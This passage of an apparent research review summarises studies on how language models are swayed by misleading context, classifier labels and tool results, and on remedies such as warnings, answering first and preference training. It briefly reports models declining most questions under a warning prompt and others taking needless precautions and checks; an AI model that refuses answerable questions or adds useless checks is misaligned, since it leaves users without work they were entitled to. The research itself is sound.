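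Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open models true statements that didn't apply to the question, such as a fact about the wrong year. In a separate call, the models recognised 62.4% of these statements as inapplicable. Even with the statements they recognised, they chose the misleading answer 20.3% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the statement. Unlike Liu and Gao's remedy, this test didn't include the result of the check in the call that produced the answer.

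A program can also insert the result of a check while the language model is writing. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), when a tool returns a result to a model solving a mathematics problem, a separate component pauses the model and calculates a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the component adds a message to trust the result.

### Warnings in question answering

Tests of warnings in question answering have given mixed results, partly because researchers measure different things. Three of them report the effect on misleading evidence and on correct evidence:

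| Test and instruction | Misleading evidence followed, before and after | Accuracy with correct evidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Song and colleagues, web search: verify conflicts with further searches | 75.4% → 70.0% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| The same test: compare results with prior knowledge | 75.4% → 67.6% | 94.2% → 90.9% |
| Wang, Chu and colleagues: use only applicable context, otherwise decline | 29.3% → 15.1% | 98.7% → 91.3% |
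| Sun, Chow and colleagues, Qwen3-4B: a general warning | 35.0% → 18.3% | 98.1% → 96.5% |

The last row comes from Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. The middle column shows how often misleading context turned a right answer into a wrong one. They asked each of 1,000 questions with no added context, and with misleading, correct and irrelevant context. The warning roughly halved the rate in the middle column, and performance with correct context fell by less than two points. But Qwen3-4B had answered 94.5% of the questions correctly without any context, and many were mathematics or reasoning problems that it could work out again. In a web search, the model often has only the search results to rely on.

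In Wang, Chu and colleagues' test, the instruction also halved the share of misleading answers, but mostly because the models stopped answering. When the prompt contained only an inapplicable statement, they declined 77.9% of questions, up from 12.2%, and got 7.0% right, down from 56.8%. They were largely following the prompt, which required them to decline when they had no applicable context.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received a wrong hint and an instruction to verify it. The instruction didn't consistently help, and mostly shifted errors between the hinted answer, other wrong answers and refusals. Evidence that settled the question worked much better. Models that received it gave the hinted answer in none of 180 responses in the main test and in one of 132 in an extension.

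*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models that could decline to answer. When they were given a misleading passage and answered anyway, 59.6% of their answers repeated its false claim and only 4.3% were correct.

The best evidence for a warning comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), which used 61 published hospital cases. Language models listed possible diagnoses, first alone and then after reading a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the right diagnosis, the share of GPT-5's lists that included it fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure closed this gap, and GPT-5 kept the benefit it got from expert reasoning. The statement had similar effects on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

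This task may be unusually easy, because a model can add its own diagnosis to a list without rejecting any of the clinician's. Ranking one diagnosis first is closer to the choice a language model faces when it must keep or override a label, and the warnings did little to help GPT-5 or Gemini rank the right diagnosis first after seeing misleading reasoning.

Labels on the evidence itself have had small effects. Yang, Song and colleagues marked false search results as having high or low reliability and told six models to consider the marks. The models adopted 74.9% of the false answers marked high and 70.3% of those marked low. The difference was smaller when the marks were numerical scores, at 73.7% for a score of 0.95 and 71.5% for 0.10.

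A language model can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. The models responded to evidence about a partner's reliability, but they often took excessive precautions and spent resources on checks that couldn't improve their decisions.

### Answering first

Having a language model answer before it sees the predictions keeps them from influencing its first answer. Liu and Gao borrowed this idea from research on people, who rely less on an AI's advice when they have to decide before seeing it.

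Having the model answer before seeing the notes was the only remedy that made true notes useful. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 5 points when the model then saw all the true notes. It also added 5 points with false assurances, but that gain wasn't significant. Liu and Gao didn't include this remedy in their final test. Their second prompt also warned that the tool was sometimes wrong and told the model to change its verdict only for a reason confirmed in the code, so the order may not explain the whole effect.

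The main risk is that the language model will stick to its first answer whether or not that answer is right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with advice much like a predictor's label. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received an answer from a fictional second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time if its first answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden.

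When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, leaving its final confidence in that answer 0.30 too low on average. When it could see the answer, its final confidence was only 0.09 too high. Seeing that answer brought Gemma closer to the Bayesian ideal only because its bias toward its own answer partly offset its overreaction to the advice. There is no reason to expect the two errors to offset each other as closely with another model or task.

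When a model tends to conform to clinicians, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for its own diagnosis first. They also found that some models change their answers too rarely. The thinking version of Qwen3-80B abandoned only 6.6% of its right diagnoses after a strong argument for a wrong one, but it corrected only 11.9% of its wrong diagnoses after an argument for the right one.

### Training models to weigh unreliable evidence

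A model trained only on examples with misleading evidence can learn to ignore all evidence, because doing so is enough to succeed in training. Sun, Chow and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.2-3B using preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse response to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. Training only on misleading context reduced the harm from such context, but it also lowered accuracy with correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%.

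The paper's own method trains on the same response pairs, in equal numbers, under all four conditions. It reduced the share of right answers that misleading context turned wrong from 31.5% to 20.6%, while accuracy with correct context rose slightly to 80.0%. For Qwen3-4B, that share fell from 35.0% to 16.3%, only two points lower than with a simple warning. The advantage of training over the warning was that accuracy with correct context stayed at 98.1%.

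Yang, Song and colleagues had less success training models to resist false web search results. Preference training reduced the adoption of false answers in three open models by only 1.1 to 4.7 points. Rewarding correct answers increased adoption in two of the three. Training on examples of good behaviour lowered all three models' accuracy when the search results were correct, even when some of the examples showed a model resisting false results. These findings may again differ from Sun, Chow and colleagues' because of the questions, since training can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

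Training a model to stay close to its evidence could make deference worse. Tamo and colleagues use a method that rewards answers the evidence supports. They acknowledge that it assumes the evidence is reliable, and that well-grounded answers may repeat errors in the sources. If a developer counted a classifier's label as evidence, such training would reward the model for copying that label.

### Labels that offer nothing to check

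Liu and Gao's separate check worked because the language model could read the code each claim was about. When the model has only a label such as "worms (0.58)" and a caption of the photograph, a second call has no more information than the first, so it can reject only answers that clearly contradict the caption.

A language model can sometimes rely on its own knowledge instead of supplied material. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), when a model had strong knowledge of a fact, it quickly became less likely to accept altered versions as the alterations grew larger. When its knowledge was weak or absent, it followed the altered version more than 70% of the time, however extreme the alteration. This is not unreasonable when the model has no other evidence, but it makes a self-check weakest on the facts where the model most needs help.

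A bare answer can also be more persuasive than one with reasons. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two on 8,627 exam-style questions. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time when the prompt contained false evidence for it, and 49% of the time when the prompt simply named it as the answer. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Lopez and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 73.9% of its correct diagnoses when given a clinician's wrong diagnosis without reasons, and 42.9% when given one with reasons. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning 16.5% without reasons and 45.7% with them.

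Developers can add evidence for the model to check the label against. In Wang, Chu and colleagues' test, a false statement alone led models to a wrong answer on 75.4% of the questions they had got right without it. Adding a statement of the correct fact reduced this to 21.0%. The rate was 3.9% when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one did. Both statements came after the question, so it isn't clear whether the first statement had more influence because it was first or because it was closer to the question. For a classifier's label, the equivalent would be a passage about the species or a second description of the photograph, perhaps placed before the label.
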